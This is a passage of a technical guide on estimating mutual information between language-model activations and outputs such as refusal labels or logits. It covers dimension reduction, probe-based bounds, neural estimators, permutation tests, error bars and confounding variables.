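Any choice that depends on the labels, including the choice of layer, counts as fitting. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) picked the layer where emotion labels clustered best, without fully separating that choice from the test data. It therefore treats its probe scores as evidence that the labels are recoverable, not as unbiased estimates for the best layer.

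A reduction that never uses the outputs can be fitted on all the prompts, because if the labels are independent of the activations, they are also independent of anything computed from the activations alone.

### Neurons, features and principal components

The simplest reduction keeps a few neurons. This works well when earlier research has identified the relevant neurons, because the choice is then fixed in advance and the coordinates keep their meaning. Searching for the most informative neurons one at a time can miss information that neurons carry only in combination.

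Learned features are an alternative to neurons. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of which are exactly zero for any one prompt. The zeros create ties, so the estimate needs one of the methods for mixed data. If the researcher only needs to know whether a feature is active, they can count the prompts in a two-by-two table instead of using nearest-neighbour distances.

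Principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce an activation to the few directions with the most variance. It needs no labels, but those directions may not be relevant to the output.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports a counterexample from linear probes trained to identify which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of SmolLM3, every Qwen3 model and the larger BLOOM models, probes that read the components holding 98% of the variance were about 9% accurate, no better than guessing. Probes that read the remaining 2% were at least 99% accurate. If the languages are equally common, that accuracy implies at least 3.2 of the possible 3.3 bits of information about the language. This pattern did not occur in two other model families, OPT and XGLM, so a researcher can't assume that it will or won't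 occur.

Even the relevant leading components may be too numerous for a nearest-neighbour method. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among unseen states and emits a symbol from each. They trained linear probes on the model's activations to recover the ideal observer's probabilities for the unseen states. Performance on held-out sequences levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 of the 2,048 principal components. The probes needed more components for the middle layers than for the early and late ones, and more for noisier sequences than for predictable ones.

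KSG works only in far fewer than a hundred dimensions. The target in these experiments was four probabilities that sum to one, so three numbers describe it completely. The probe's output reduces the activation to three dimensions, while PCA needs dozens because it is computed without the target.

In other studies, the number of components needed varies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that peak probe accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points between 4 and 64 components, which suggests that a few can be enough for some behaviours. In *State of Mind* (2026), which models brain activity rather than language, 12 of 2,048 components gave half of the full probe's score and about 100 gave 90% of it. PCA still beat random directions there, with the leading 32 components scoring 4.0% on one task, compared with 1.5% for 32 random directions.

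The share of variance retained is a weak guide to how much relevant information the components keep. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* kept 128 components that held only 52.7% of the variance, yet its probes detected whether an error had propagated with 86.2% accuracy. A better check is to train one probe on the chosen components and another on the full activation, then compare them on new prompts. If the probe trained on the full activation does much better, the components have lost relevant information.

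### A probe's score as a summary

For a yes-or-no label, the ideal summary of an activation x is a single number, the true probability s(x) of refusal given x. Then I(s(X);Y) = I(X;Y), because the label depends on x only through s(x). A trained probe only approximates this probability, so its score usually carries less information about the label than the activation does, and never more.

The researcher trains the probe on one group of prompts, computes its score for each prompt in another group, and applies Ross's estimator to the scores and labels. The estimator then works in one continuous dimension, where a few hundred prompts give a usable estimate. With more than two labels, the probe produces one fewer independent score than there are labels.

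The same method works for a logit. A regression predicts the logit from the activation, and KSG estimates the mutual information between the predicted and actual values on new prompts. This also avoids having to scale a long activation against a single logit. However, an ordinary regression predicts only the average logit, so the predicted value misses the relationship if the activation is related to the logit's spread but not to its average.

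### Sliced mutual information

Random projections need no training. Sliced mutual information projects the activation and the output each onto a random direction in its own space, computes the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many pairs of directions. Each estimate is two-dimensional, so KSG is accurate and needs few samples. The average is zero exactly when the activation and output are independent.

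The result is a different quantity from mutual information, though, and can behave in the opposite way. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, derive it exactly for pairs of Gaussian vectors whose coordinates match one to one. As the correlation in each pair approaches one, the mutual information grows without limit. The sliced value levels off at

½[ψ(d/2) − ψ((d − 1)/2)],

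which is an equivalent form of their result. In ten dimensions this is 0.059 nat. For large d it is close to 1/(2d), because two random directions in a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, and projections onto them have little to do with each other.

If a logit exactly equals one of an activation's 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, the true mutual information is infinite, but the same formula gives a sliced value of 0.00012 nat. This is well below the random scatter of a single KSG estimate from 10,000 prompts.

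Sliced mutual information also rises when vectors repeat the same information across their coordinates. Replacing every coordinate of each vector with its first coordinate lowers the mutual information but raises the sliced value. Sliced mutual information therefore violates the data processing inequality, and an increase from one layer to the next could mean only that the network has repeated the same information in more directions. In simulations with 10,000 samples and 128 pairs of directions, Semenenko and colleagues saw the same early levelling-off in all four distributions, three of which were not Gaussian.

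Max-sliced mutual information uses the best directions instead of random ones. It is a lower bound on mutual information, but it misses any information in the other directions. Finding the best directions requires fitting them to the outputs, so the estimate again needs separate prompts.

### Learned compression followed by KSG

When the output is a long vector, such as an embedding of the answer, both the activation and the output need compressing. Compressing them separately can discard the information they share. If the two vectors have thousands of independent coordinates and only one related pair, a compressor designed to preserve each vector as a whole may drop that pair, because keeping it does little to preserve either vector.

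Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, address this with latent mutual information, or LMI. Two networks each compress one variable to eight numbers. Four more networks try to reconstruct both variables from each compressed code, and training minimises the sum of the four squared errors. Reconstructing Y from the code for X pushes that code to retain what X and Y have in common. Half of the samples train the networks, and KSG estimates the mutual information between the two codes on the other half. (Abdelaleem and colleagues describe LMI as compressing the variables independently, which overlooks this cross-prediction.)

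Gowri and colleagues first tested LMI on 2,000 samples of paired Gaussian vectors. Each vector had 10 to 5,000 coordinates, and one to nine pairs of coordinates were related. The true mutual information ranged from 0 to 2 bits. KSG, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely above 100 coordinates. LMI remained stable up to 5,000 coordinates when few pairs were related, and it had the smallest error of the four estimators in 83% of the settings.

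They also measured how many samples each method needed to come within 0.1 bit of a true value of 1 bit, with one related pair and up to 10,000 samples:

| Method | Result as coordinates increased from 1 to 50 on each side |
|---|---|
| KSG | Failed from 13 coordinates |
| MINE | Failed from 25 coordinates |
| InfoNCE | Failed from 37 coordinates |
| LMI | At most 4,000 samples at every size |

LMI lost this advantage when every coordinate was related to its counterpart, since the shared structure then had as many dimensions as the data.

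Their tests on real data used pairs of digit images with 784 pixels and pairs of protein embeddings with 1,024 coordinates. They paired the items so that the two shared only the information in a binary label, which set the true mutual information between 0 and 1 bit. With about 4,400 to 5,000 samples, LMI was consistently close to the true value. KSG's estimates ranked the datasets well but were too low, by different amounts for images and proteins. A researcher comparing KSG estimates across two kinds of data could therefore mistake a difference in bias for a difference in information.

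In one application, they estimated about 2.8 bits between the embeddings of ligands and the receptors they bind to, and about 0.8 bit between the embeddings of kinases (enzymes that modify other proteins) and their targets. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were close to zero. The true values are unknown, but a classifier built from the same compressed codes could identify interacting pairs among proteins it had not been trained on, so at least some of the dependence is real.

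LMI misses dependence that needs more dimensions than its codes have, and it inherits KSG's failure on nearly deterministic relationships. Gowri and colleagues prove that the true mutual information between the codes cannot exceed that between the original variables, but little else is known about when the method works. In the earlier 500-coordinate test, LMI estimated at most 1.6 of the 4 bits. Codes that captured eight of the ten latent pairs would have held 3.2 bits, so the size of the codes doesn't fully explain the error.

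Using a compressor trained on other data can avoid learning one from scarce data. Foresti and colleagues trained an image network to produce 16-number embeddings of photographs, then paired photographs by class so they knew the true mutual information. KSG's error was at most 0.01 nat at every true value from 0 to 2.3 nats. With 512-number embeddings, KSG did not finish in the time allowed. The result is encouraging, but the paired photographs shared only their class, and image networks are good at separating classes.

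### Neighbourhoods that fit the local geometry

Lord, Sun and Bollt (2017), in *Geometric k-nearest neighbor estimation of entropy and mutual information*, keep all the coordinates but replace the cubic neighbourhoods with ellipsoids that stretch to fit the nearby samples. This helps when the data lie in thin, slanted bands, but like the local non-uniformity correction, it would need too many neighbours to work on whole activations.

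*Estimating Mutual Information via Geodesic kNN* (Marx and Fischer, 2021) keeps the KSG formula but measures distances along the surface on which the data lie. It learns these distances with a geodesic forest, a collection of decision trees. According to *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023), this method improves on KSG in high dimensions and when many variables are noise, but its estimates are still usually too low. In the 500-coordinate test, likewise, its estimate was less than half of the true mutual information. For activations, reducing the dimension first is more promising.

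### A lower bound from a probe's predictions

A probe that outputs probabilities can give a lower bound without any neighbours. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y given activation x. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y|x) over true pairs, and it satisfies

cross-entropy = H(Y|X) + average divergence between the true probabilities and q.

The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another) is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|X). Subtracting both from H(Y) gives

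I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − expected cross-entropy on new data.

The gap between the two sides is exactly the average divergence, so the bound is tight when the probe's probabilities are correct.

In the earlier table of 1,000 prompts, a fifth of the prompts have a high coordinate. The model refuses 40% of the time when the coordinate is high and 2.5% when it is low, so H(Y) is 0.469 bit. A probe that outputs those two probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.329 bit. The bound is therefore 0.469 − 0.329 = 0.140 bit, which equals the coordinate's true mutual information with refusal.

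Now suppose the probe is overconfident and outputs 80% and 1%. When the coordinate is high, its average loss is

0.4 × 0.322 + 0.6 × 2.322 = 1.522 bits.

When the coordinate is low, the average loss is 0.180 bit. The overall cross-entropy is 0.2 × 1.522 + 0.8 × 0.180 = 0.449 bit, and the bound drops to 0.020 bit. At 90% and 1% the bound would be −0.086 bit, which is valid but useless.

All three probes separate the same two groups of prompts, so their scores all carry 0.140 bit. Overconfidence doesn't affect an estimate from the scores, but the cross-entropy bound requires good probabilities. Researchers can often recover most of the information that the bound misses by recalibrating the probabilities on prompts not used for the final measurement.

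Here too, the cross-entropy needs to be measured on prompts the probe wasn't trained on. A probe with more coordinates than training prompts can reach a cross-entropy near zero on those prompts even when the labels are random, and the formula would then return nearly H(Y). The guarantee applies to the expected cross-entropy, so a value calculated from a finite test set can exceed the true mutual information by chance. With 1,000 test prompts, the 0.140 bit in this example has a standard error of about 0.02 bit.

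For a logit, H(Y) becomes the differential entropy h(Y), which is usually unknown. Replacing it with an estimate breaks the guarantee, because an estimate that is too high raises the supposed lower bound. One way around this is to transform the logit by rank so that it follows a standard normal distribution, as Holmes and Nemenman do. Its entropy is then known, and since no distribution with a given variance has more entropy than a Gaussian,

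I(X;Y) ≥ −½ log(1 − R²),

where R² is the expected share of the transformed logit's variance that a regression explains on new prompts. An R² of 0.5 guarantees 0.35 nat, or 0.5 bit, however many coordinates the activation has.

### Information that a particular kind of probe can use

The probe bound can be far below the true mutual information if the probe is too simple. V-information turns this limitation into a definition. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to measure the information that a chosen class of predictors, V, can use. It is the best expected cross-entropy that predictors in V can achieve without seeing X, minus the best they can achieve when they see it:

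I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the V-information equals the mutual information. If V is smaller but includes every constant prediction, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and the V-information lies between zero and the mutual information.

In the earlier example of a label that is 1 when two fair bits differ, the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe can do no better than predict 50% every time, so its V-information is zero. If a later layer computes a coordinate that indicates whether the bits differ, a linear probe can predict the label from it, and the V-information rises to one bit while the mutual information stays the same.

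This makes V-information a better match than mutual information for many questions about layers. When the activation determines the prompt, the true mutual information is the same at nearly every layer, but the information that a linear probe can use may rise and fall. A researcher estimates V-information by training the best probe of the chosen kind and subtracting its cross-entropy on new prompts from H(Y). The probe bound uses the same calculation but interprets the result differently. V-information depends on the class of probe, so a report of it has to specify the class. It is also generally not symmetric in X and Y.

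A network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can use. In the hidden Markov experiments that required tracking the unseen state over many steps, probes recovered the state's probabilities well from the first few layers. But when Dai and colleagues replaced the whole activation at one of those layers with one from another sequence, the model's prediction did not change accordingly.

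### Neural estimators

Neural estimators are mainly useful when the output is a vector, because a probe can't easily assign probabilities to a whole embedding. Most train a network called a critic, which assigns a number T(x,y) to each pair of activation x and output y. The best critic gives high values to pairs that occur more often than they would by chance.

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, relies on the inequality

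I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over true pairs − log(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs).

The shuffled average is unreliable when the dependence is strong. Suppose an activation and an embedding each identify one of 1,000 equally common topics, and the topics always agree. The true mutual information is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The best critic has eᵀ equal to 1,000 when the topics match and close to zero otherwise, but only one shuffled pair in 1,000 matches. About 90% of batches of 100 shuffled pairs contain no match, which makes the logarithm of the average very negative and the estimate far too high. A batch with one match gives an average of 10 and an estimate of 4.6 nats, which is too low. SMILE, a variant of MINE, limits the range of T to reduce this variation between batches, but this adds some bias.

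InfoNCE avoids the rare large values by turning the problem into picking the true output from those in a batch of K pairs. For each activation, it computes the true output's share of the total eᵀ over the batch's outputs, multiplies it by K and takes the logarithm. The share can't exceed one, so the estimate can't exceed log K, and raising that limit by one bit requires doubling the batch.

This limit doesn't matter for behaviour labels, which rarely have more than a bit or two of entropy. But the best critic for labels is log[p(y|x)/p(y)], which can be computed directly from a classifier's probabilities, so a probe serves the same purpose and is simpler.

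#### The strongest recent methods

In the most useful recent work, Abdelaleem and colleagues test when neural estimators fail. They recommend starting with InfoNCE and widening the critic's internal embedding until the estimate stops rising. They extrapolate from subsets, as described earlier, only if the trend is close to a straight line. If the estimate is near log K, they switch to SMILE–VSIB, which adds random noise to the critic's internal embeddings and penalises embeddings that are too specific to individual samples. When they raised the true value in the 500-coordinate test to 8 bits, InfoNCE's estimate stayed near its 7-bit limit and SMILE's rose far too high as the sample grew. SMILE–VSIB remained accurate from a few hundred samples upward.

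In *FMMI*, Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025) train a flow to turn shuffled pairs into true pairs. A flow is a network that gradually moves samples from one distribution to another. The mutual information equals the average rate at which the flow compresses volume, so the method doesn't have to average large exponentials. They report better results than competing estimators on difficult data, including high-dimensional data and data with high mutual information. The error bound they prove shrinks only as N^(−1/(d+5)), where d is the number of coordinates that the flow moves. Good results in high dimensions must therefore depend on the data being simpler than the theorem assumes.

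Foresti and colleagues did not include FMMI or SMILE–VSIB in their July 2026 comparison. Of the methods they tested, KSG beat MINE and InfoNCE on data with one to three coordinates per variable, especially when the mutual information was high. On Gaussian data with 64 coordinates per variable and 100,000 samples, the diffusion method MINDE estimated about 100 nats when the true value was 128. After a change of coordinates that made each variable uniform but left the true value the same, it estimated only about 50. They also found that neural estimators do better when the data is compressed first. MINE's error was at most 0.02 nat on the 16-number photograph embeddings, but up to 0.40 nat on raw images of digits, even though the digits are simpler pictures.

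Which estimator is most accurate in low dimensions also depends on the test. *NMINE* (2026) describes a neural estimator of normalised mutual information that was more accurate than a KSG-based one on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to small samples of low-dimensional data and calculates the mutual information from the fitted density. With 200 samples of two related numbers, its estimates agreed with the true values and came with error bars. KSG with k = 1 was close but had a noticeable bias at some settings, and MINE's estimates varied more. The mixture method's formula for categories assumes that all categories are equally common, so it would need different weights for a rare behaviour.

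### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on the output, and then on how many dimensions the relationship between activation and output involves. The sample sizes below are rough guides that assume the behaviour is not rare.

| Output | Activation and data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour label | A few coordinates chosen in advance; several hundred prompts | Ross's estimator |
| Behaviour label | Whole activation; 1,000 prompts or more | Train a probe on one part; on the other, calculate the probe bound and apply Ross's estimator to the scores |
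| Next token | Final layer, last position | The model's own probabilities |
| Next token | Earlier layer; many thousands of prompts | Probe bound, with tokens grouped if many are rare |
| One logit | One or two coordinates; several hundred prompts | KSG, or a Gaussian mixture for small samples |
| One logit | Whole activation; 1,000 prompts or more | Regression on one part, then KSG between predicted and actual logits on the other |
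| Embedding | Whole activation, with a simple relationship; several thousand prompts | LMI, or InfoNCE with checks on subsets |
| Embedding | As above, but InfoNCE is near log K | SMILE–VSIB, with the same checks |

For a rare behaviour, the number of positive examples matters more than the total. If a researcher splits a thousand prompts with ten refusals in half, only five refusals are left for training a probe. The only workable way to reduce the activation's dimension may then be to use two or three coordinates chosen from earlier research.

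With a few hundred prompts and no prior idea of which coordinates matter, you may still detect a large relationship, but you are unlikely to measure it accurately. More prompts also won't help if the embedding depends on the activation through hundreds of weak, separate relationships, as the tests with 100 and 500 latent pairs showed.

Running both a probe and a nearest-neighbour estimator is useful because they fail in different ways. If the probe bound on new prompts exceeds the nearest-neighbour estimate for the whole activation by more than random error can explain, the estimate is too low and the bound is the better figure to report. If the nearest-neighbour estimate is much higher, the probe may be too simple or badly calibrated, but duplicate prompts or several tokens from the same answer can produce the same gap. The researcher should rule those out before concluding that the activation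 contains information the probe missed.

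## Testing for dependence and putting error bars on the estimate

An estimate of 0.05 nat could come from a weak relationship between activation and output, or from random scatter around zero. To tell the two apart, a researcher compares the estimate with estimates from data in which any relationship has been removed. KSG suits this comparison because its estimates average exactly zero on independent data, however small the sample.

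### Zero on average for independent variables

Kraskov and colleagues discovered this property by simulation. Both versions of KSG averaged zero on independent variables for every k, sample size and distribution they tried, although they had expected large errors in very small samples. They conjectured that the average is zero if and only if the variables are independent, but wrote, "We have no proof for this very surprising result." Four years later, *MIC* (Kraskov and Grassberger, 2008) still had only numerical evidence.

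A counting argument that appears in neither paper proves the "if" half of the conjecture. A radius grows around one sample, taking in the activations and outputs of the other N − 1 samples one at a time, and stops once k complete pairs are inside. If activations and outputs are independent, every way of pairing the N − 1 activations with the N − 1 outputs is equally likely.

Suppose first that all the activations come inside before any of the outputs. The radius then stops at the k-th output, so nx is N − 1 and ny is k − 1, and the sample contributes ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(N) − ψ(k) = 0. Repeatedly swapping an activation with an output next to it in the order leads from this case to every other case, and no swap changes the expected contribution. If a activations and b outputs are already inside, a swap changes it by an amount proportional to

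(k − 1)(N − a − b + k − 2) P(k − 1) − (a − k + 2)(b − k + 2) P(k − 2),

where P(c) is the probability that exactly c complete pairs are among them. These are hypergeometric probabilities, like those for drawing cards without replacement, and they make the two terms equal. The result extends to I₂, because using the rectangle lowers the expected digamma terms by exactly the 1/k that its formula subtracts.

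Three pairs are enough to see the result. Let the activation coordinates be 0, 1 and 3 and the outputs 0, 1.2 and 3.4. With k = 1, the six possible pairings give these estimates:

| Outputs paired with 0, 1 and 3 | I₁ (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0, 1.2, 3.4 | 0.500 |
| 1.2, 0, 3.4 | 0.167 |
| 3.4, 1.2, 0 | 0.167 |
| 3.4, 0, 1.2 | −0.167 |
| 0, 3.4, 1.2 | −0.333 |
| 1.2, 3.4, 0 | −0.333 |

They add up to zero. The argument works in any number of dimensions and for any distribution, as long as no two distances are equal and the samples are independent of one another.

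The "only if" half is false for finite samples. With two samples and k = 1, the estimate is always zero, however strongly the variables depend on each other, so an average of zero does not prove independence.

The average over shuffled data also can't correct an estimate. Some researchers shuffle the outputs, treat the average estimate as the estimator's bias and subtract it. For KSG that average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. In the earlier test with 500 coordinates on each side, KSG estimates reached at most 2.8 of the 4 bits, and the subtraction would not have reduced that error.

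### The permutation test

Even when X and Y are independent, roughly half of all estimates will be above zero. A permutation test measures how unusual a particular estimate would be:

1. Estimate the mutual information from the original pairs.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the prompts, leave the activations where they are, and estimate again with the same k, scaling and software.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, typically 999.
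4. Calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffled estimates at least as large as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the original estimate is 0.05 nat and 17 of the 999 shuffled estimates are at least as large, then p = 18/1,000 = 0.018, and a test at the 5% level rejects independence. If none were as large, p would be 0.001, the smallest value that 999 shuffles can give.

Adding the ones includes the original arrangement among the possible arrangements. If activations and outputs are independent, the original is no different from a shuffle, so its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 and has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. Some software and the formula in the supplement by Popescu and colleagues leave out the ones and can therefore give p = 0, which no finite number of shuffles justifies. The omission hardly matters with 999 shuffles, but with 19 it can give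 p = 0 when the correct value is 0.05.

The test's validity comes from the ranking, so the test stays valid even when the estimator is badly biased, k is unsuitable, the activation has too many dimensions, or the density violates every condition in the convergence theorems.

Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information*, prove that if the variables are independent, a test called MINT run at level q gives a false alarm with probability at most q, for every k, every number of shuffles and every sample size. MINT estimates entropies with a weighted version of the Kozachenko–Leonenko formula instead of KSG. Shuffling doesn't change the entropy of the activations or that of the outputs, so MINT only has to recalculate the joint entropy. KSG also has to recalculate its marginal counts, because its radii change with every shuffle.

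### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. The permutation procedure controls false alarms but does not guarantee power. For example, pairing a 4,096-coordinate activation with a single standardised logit can make KSG return zero whatever their relationship. Every shuffle then gives zero too, so all 999 tie with the original and p = 1. A high p-value can therefore mean either that the variables are independent or that the estimator is insensitive to their relationship.

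An inaccurate estimator can still give a powerful test for dependence. In the earlier example with one informative coordinate and 4,095 noisy ones, Ross's estimator returned roughly 0.2 bit instead of 0.91. But 58% of the 1,000 nearest neighbours shared the prompt's label, compared with the 50%, give or take about 2 percentage points, expected with shuffled labels. A permutation test would therefore almost certainly detect the dependence.

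Weak relationships are much harder to detect with a small k. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.1 share only 0.007 bit. With k = 1 and 200 samples, the KSG estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.12 bit at a correlation of 0.6. If the standard deviation is similar for weaker correlations, detecting 0.007 bit four times out of five would take about 340,000 samples. An ordinary correlation test would need fewer than 1,000, but it would miss relationships that KSG can detect.

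A larger k reduces the scatter, and the bias it adds doesn't cause false alarms, because the average estimate on independent data stays at zero for every k. Kraskov and Grassberger suggest values up to about a tenth of the sample size when bias is not a concern, which is more cautious than the limit of half the sample size suggested in 2004. With a very large k, the test can miss a relationship confined to a few unusual prompts.

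Trying several values of k and reporting the smallest p-value would invalidate the test. Berrett and Samworth suggest either choosing the k whose joint entropy estimates vary least between shuffled datasets, or averaging the entropy estimates over a range of k, from 1 to 20 in their simulations. Averaging preserves the false-alarm guarantee because it treats the original and shuffled datasets identically.

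They also prove that, within a broad class of densities, the power of MINT approaches 100% as the sample grows if the mutual information stays above some fixed amount. The result requires k to grow faster than (log N)² but more slowly than N/(log N)², so it doesn't cover a fixed k such as 3, although the guarantee against false alarms does. The power result also gives no sample size at which the power becomes adequate.

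If the researcher knows the distribution of one variable and can draw new values from it, MINT can detect amounts of information that shrink faster than 1/√N. This requires the densities to have a smoothness (roughly, the number of well-behaved derivatives) greater than half the total number of coordinates. The smoothness must be greater than 1 for one activation coordinate and one logit, but greater than 2,048 for a whole activation of 4,096 coordinates and one logit, so this theorem is no more useful for whole activations than the convergence theorems are.

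### When shuffling is not valid

Shuffling is valid only if every arrangement of the outputs would be equally likely under independence. Data from language models often violate this condition.

#### Several tokens or answers from one prompt

In the earlier example, 50 answers were labelled by coin flip, with 30 activations from each, and Ross's estimator returned 1 bit. Shuffling the 1,500 labels individually would give activations from the same answer different labels and bring the estimate down to about zero, so the test would give p = 0.001 even though the original labels were random.

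The researcher should instead shuffle the labels between answers, so that all 30 activations from one answer receive the same new label. The test is then valid but has no power, because every activation's nearest neighbours come from its own answer and still share its label after the shuffle. Each shuffled estimate is therefore also 1 bit, and p is always 1. To restore power, the researcher can search for neighbours only among other answers, in both the original and the shuffled data. A simpler option is to use one activation per answer.

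Similarly, if the researcher collects five answers to each prompt, the five labels should move together to another prompt. The labels for a whole family of near-identical prompts should also move together.

#### Changes over time

Two quantities that both drift will appear related even if neither affects the other. This could happen when a researcher records activations while a model is still training, or pools early and late tokens of long answers.

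Papadopoulos and Psannis used the separately trained agents described earlier to compare several repairs. Using sequences of random zeros and ones generated without agents, they confirmed that drift caused the false alarms. Removing the trend while keeping the overall entropy fixed lowered the false-alarm rate from 100% to the intended level.

| Method | False alarms in a social dilemma game | False alarms in a coordination game |
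|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shifting one whole series in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discarding the early part of training | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffling within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shifting a series keeps its internal order but matches early values of one agent with late values of another, which destroys their shared drift. Shuffling within short blocks preserves the drift, because the drift changes little inside a block. Any number of blocks from 16 to 256 worked. Discarding early training removed two-thirds of each run and still left too many false alarms in the coordination game.

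Block shuffling also kept most of the test's power to detect real links. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added artificial links between agents in the social dilemma, it detected 82.5% of them, compared with 58.0% for a method that conditions on training time. However, block shuffling can miss an influence that builds up slowly over the whole run, because the shuffled data retain it. Its false-alarm rate also rose to 9.80% when the social dilemma had four learning agents instead of one. The same reasoning applies to KSG, but the block length for activations would have to be checked separately on data where the activations and outputs are unrelated.

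#### Many layers at once

A researcher who tests every layer of an 80-layer model at the 5% level will get four false alarms on average if no layer carries any information about the output. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and several adjacent layers with low p-values may provide little more evidence than one.

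The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 80 layers the threshold becomes 0.000625. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no layer can reach that threshold. This correction therefore requires at least 1,599 shuffles.

Comparing each layer's estimate with the maximum across layers usually has more power than Bonferroni's correction, because it takes account of the similarity between layers. The researcher shuffles the outputs 999 times, applies each shuffle to all 80 layers, and records the highest of the 80 estimates each time. A layer passes if its original estimate is higher than 95% of those maxima. If some layers have noisier estimates than others, dividing each layer's estimates by their standard deviation across the shuffles stops the noisy layers from setting the threshold for the rest.

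The number of tests includes everything the researcher tried. Eighty layers, three token positions and two definitions of refusal make 480 tests, even if the published figure shows only one position and one definition.

If the researcher has fitted a probe or some other reduction to the outputs, the test must use held-out prompts or refit the reduction after every shuffle. Otherwise the fitting raises the original estimate but not the shuffled ones it is compared with.

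### Error bars

A permutation test measures how much estimates vary when the variables are independent. That variation can differ when the variables depend on each other, so the test doesn't provide an error bar for an estimate of 0.3 bit.

The bootstrap can't estimate this uncertainty because it creates duplicate points, which inflate KSG's estimates, as described earlier. About 63% of the points in a bootstrap sample have at least one exact copy. Holmes and Nemenman also point out that the standard bootstrap works only for quantities that are linear in the underlying distribution, which mutual information is not.

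They instead split the data into non-overlapping parts, which creates no copies. The method assumes that the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N. This held in their tests on Gaussian data with more than about 50 samples, and also on log-normal data after they had transformed each variable to a normal distribution.

Suppose a researcher divides 1,000 prompts at random into five groups of 200, and the estimates from the groups are 0.20, 0.35, 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31 bit. Their sample variance is 0.00615, so the standard deviation for a group of 200 is 0.078 bit. The full dataset is five times as large, so the variance of its estimate is 0.00615/5 = 0.00123 and the standard deviation is 0.035 bit. If the estimate from all 1,000 prompts is 0.30 bit, the researcher can report 0.30 ± 0.035 bit.

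Five numbers give only a rough idea of a variance. Holmes and Nemenman therefore repeat the calculation for different numbers of groups, usually up to ten, and combine the results as

variance for N samples = Σ [(n − 1)/n] s²ₙ / Σ (n − 1),

where n is the number of groups and s²ₙ is the sample variance of their n estimates. With every n from 2 to 10, their formula for the uncertainty of this variance gives about 21%, or about 10% for the error bar itself. That is somewhat optimistic, because it treats the different splits as independent when they all reuse the same data. For the same reason, they advise against averaging over many random splits into the same number of groups.

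If the data include several samples per prompt, all the samples from one prompt should go into the same group. Otherwise the groups will be more alike than groups of new data would be.

#### What the error bars leave out

These error bars measure the estimate's scatter but don't account for its bias. Gorle and Weissman prove that in their Gaussian model the upper limit on the variance is the same however little noise there is, whereas the bias depends on the noise. When the data are nearly deterministic, the error bar can therefore shrink around an incorrect estimate.

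The same groups of prompts can be used for the earlier check on whether the estimate drifts with sample size. The five groups above average 0.31 bit, close to the 0.30 bit from the full dataset. If they had averaged 0.15 bit, the full-dataset estimate would probably be wrong too.

As another check, the estimate should be stable over a range of k around the chosen value. A small k can cause errors in either direction, because fluctuations in the marginal counts push the estimate up while the finer resolution reduces the downward error. Holmes and Nemenman found that k = 4 gave less drift than k = 20 and less scatter than k = 1, both in data on two proteins in 335 mouse cells and in their Gaussian example.

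An estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. When KSG returns zero because a long activation is paired with one logit, it does so for every sample size and every small k, so the estimate doesn't drift and its error bar is also zero. To help catch such errors, the researcher can replace the real output with an artificial one that depends on the activation to a known degree, then check whether the estimator recovers that degree of dependence.

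### Shared causes

A statistically significant and accurate estimate can still mislead if a third variable accounts for the relationship. Suppose half the prompts are about weapons and half about gardening, and the model refuses 40% of the first group and 2.5% of the second. An activation coordinate that is high for weapons and low for gardening then has 0.176 bit of mutual information with refusal, but none among prompts on the same topic. Prompt length can have the same effect if it influences both the activation and the output.

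Conditional mutual information measures the information that X and Y share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z).

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, as in the weapons example with topic as Z. It can also be larger than the ordinary mutual information. In the earlier example of two fair bits, the first bit provides one bit of information about Y only once the second is known.

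In a language model, every activation at a prompt token is a function of the prompt, so if Z were the entire prompt, the conditional mutual information would be zero for every layer and every output. Useful choices of Z describe only part of the prompt, such as its topic or length. Variables that the output affects are poor choices. For example, refusals are usually short, so the length of the answer would reveal much of the label.

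#### Topics and other categories

When Z is a category, such as the prompt's topic, the researcher can estimate the mutual information within each category and average the results, weighted by the number of prompts. To test for dependence, they shuffle outputs only among prompts in the same category. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is valid because X and Y are independent within each category if they are independent given Z. Prompt length in tokens is a whole number, so the same method works if enough prompts have exactly the same length. Prompts that are alone in their category contribute nothing.

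#### Continuous variables

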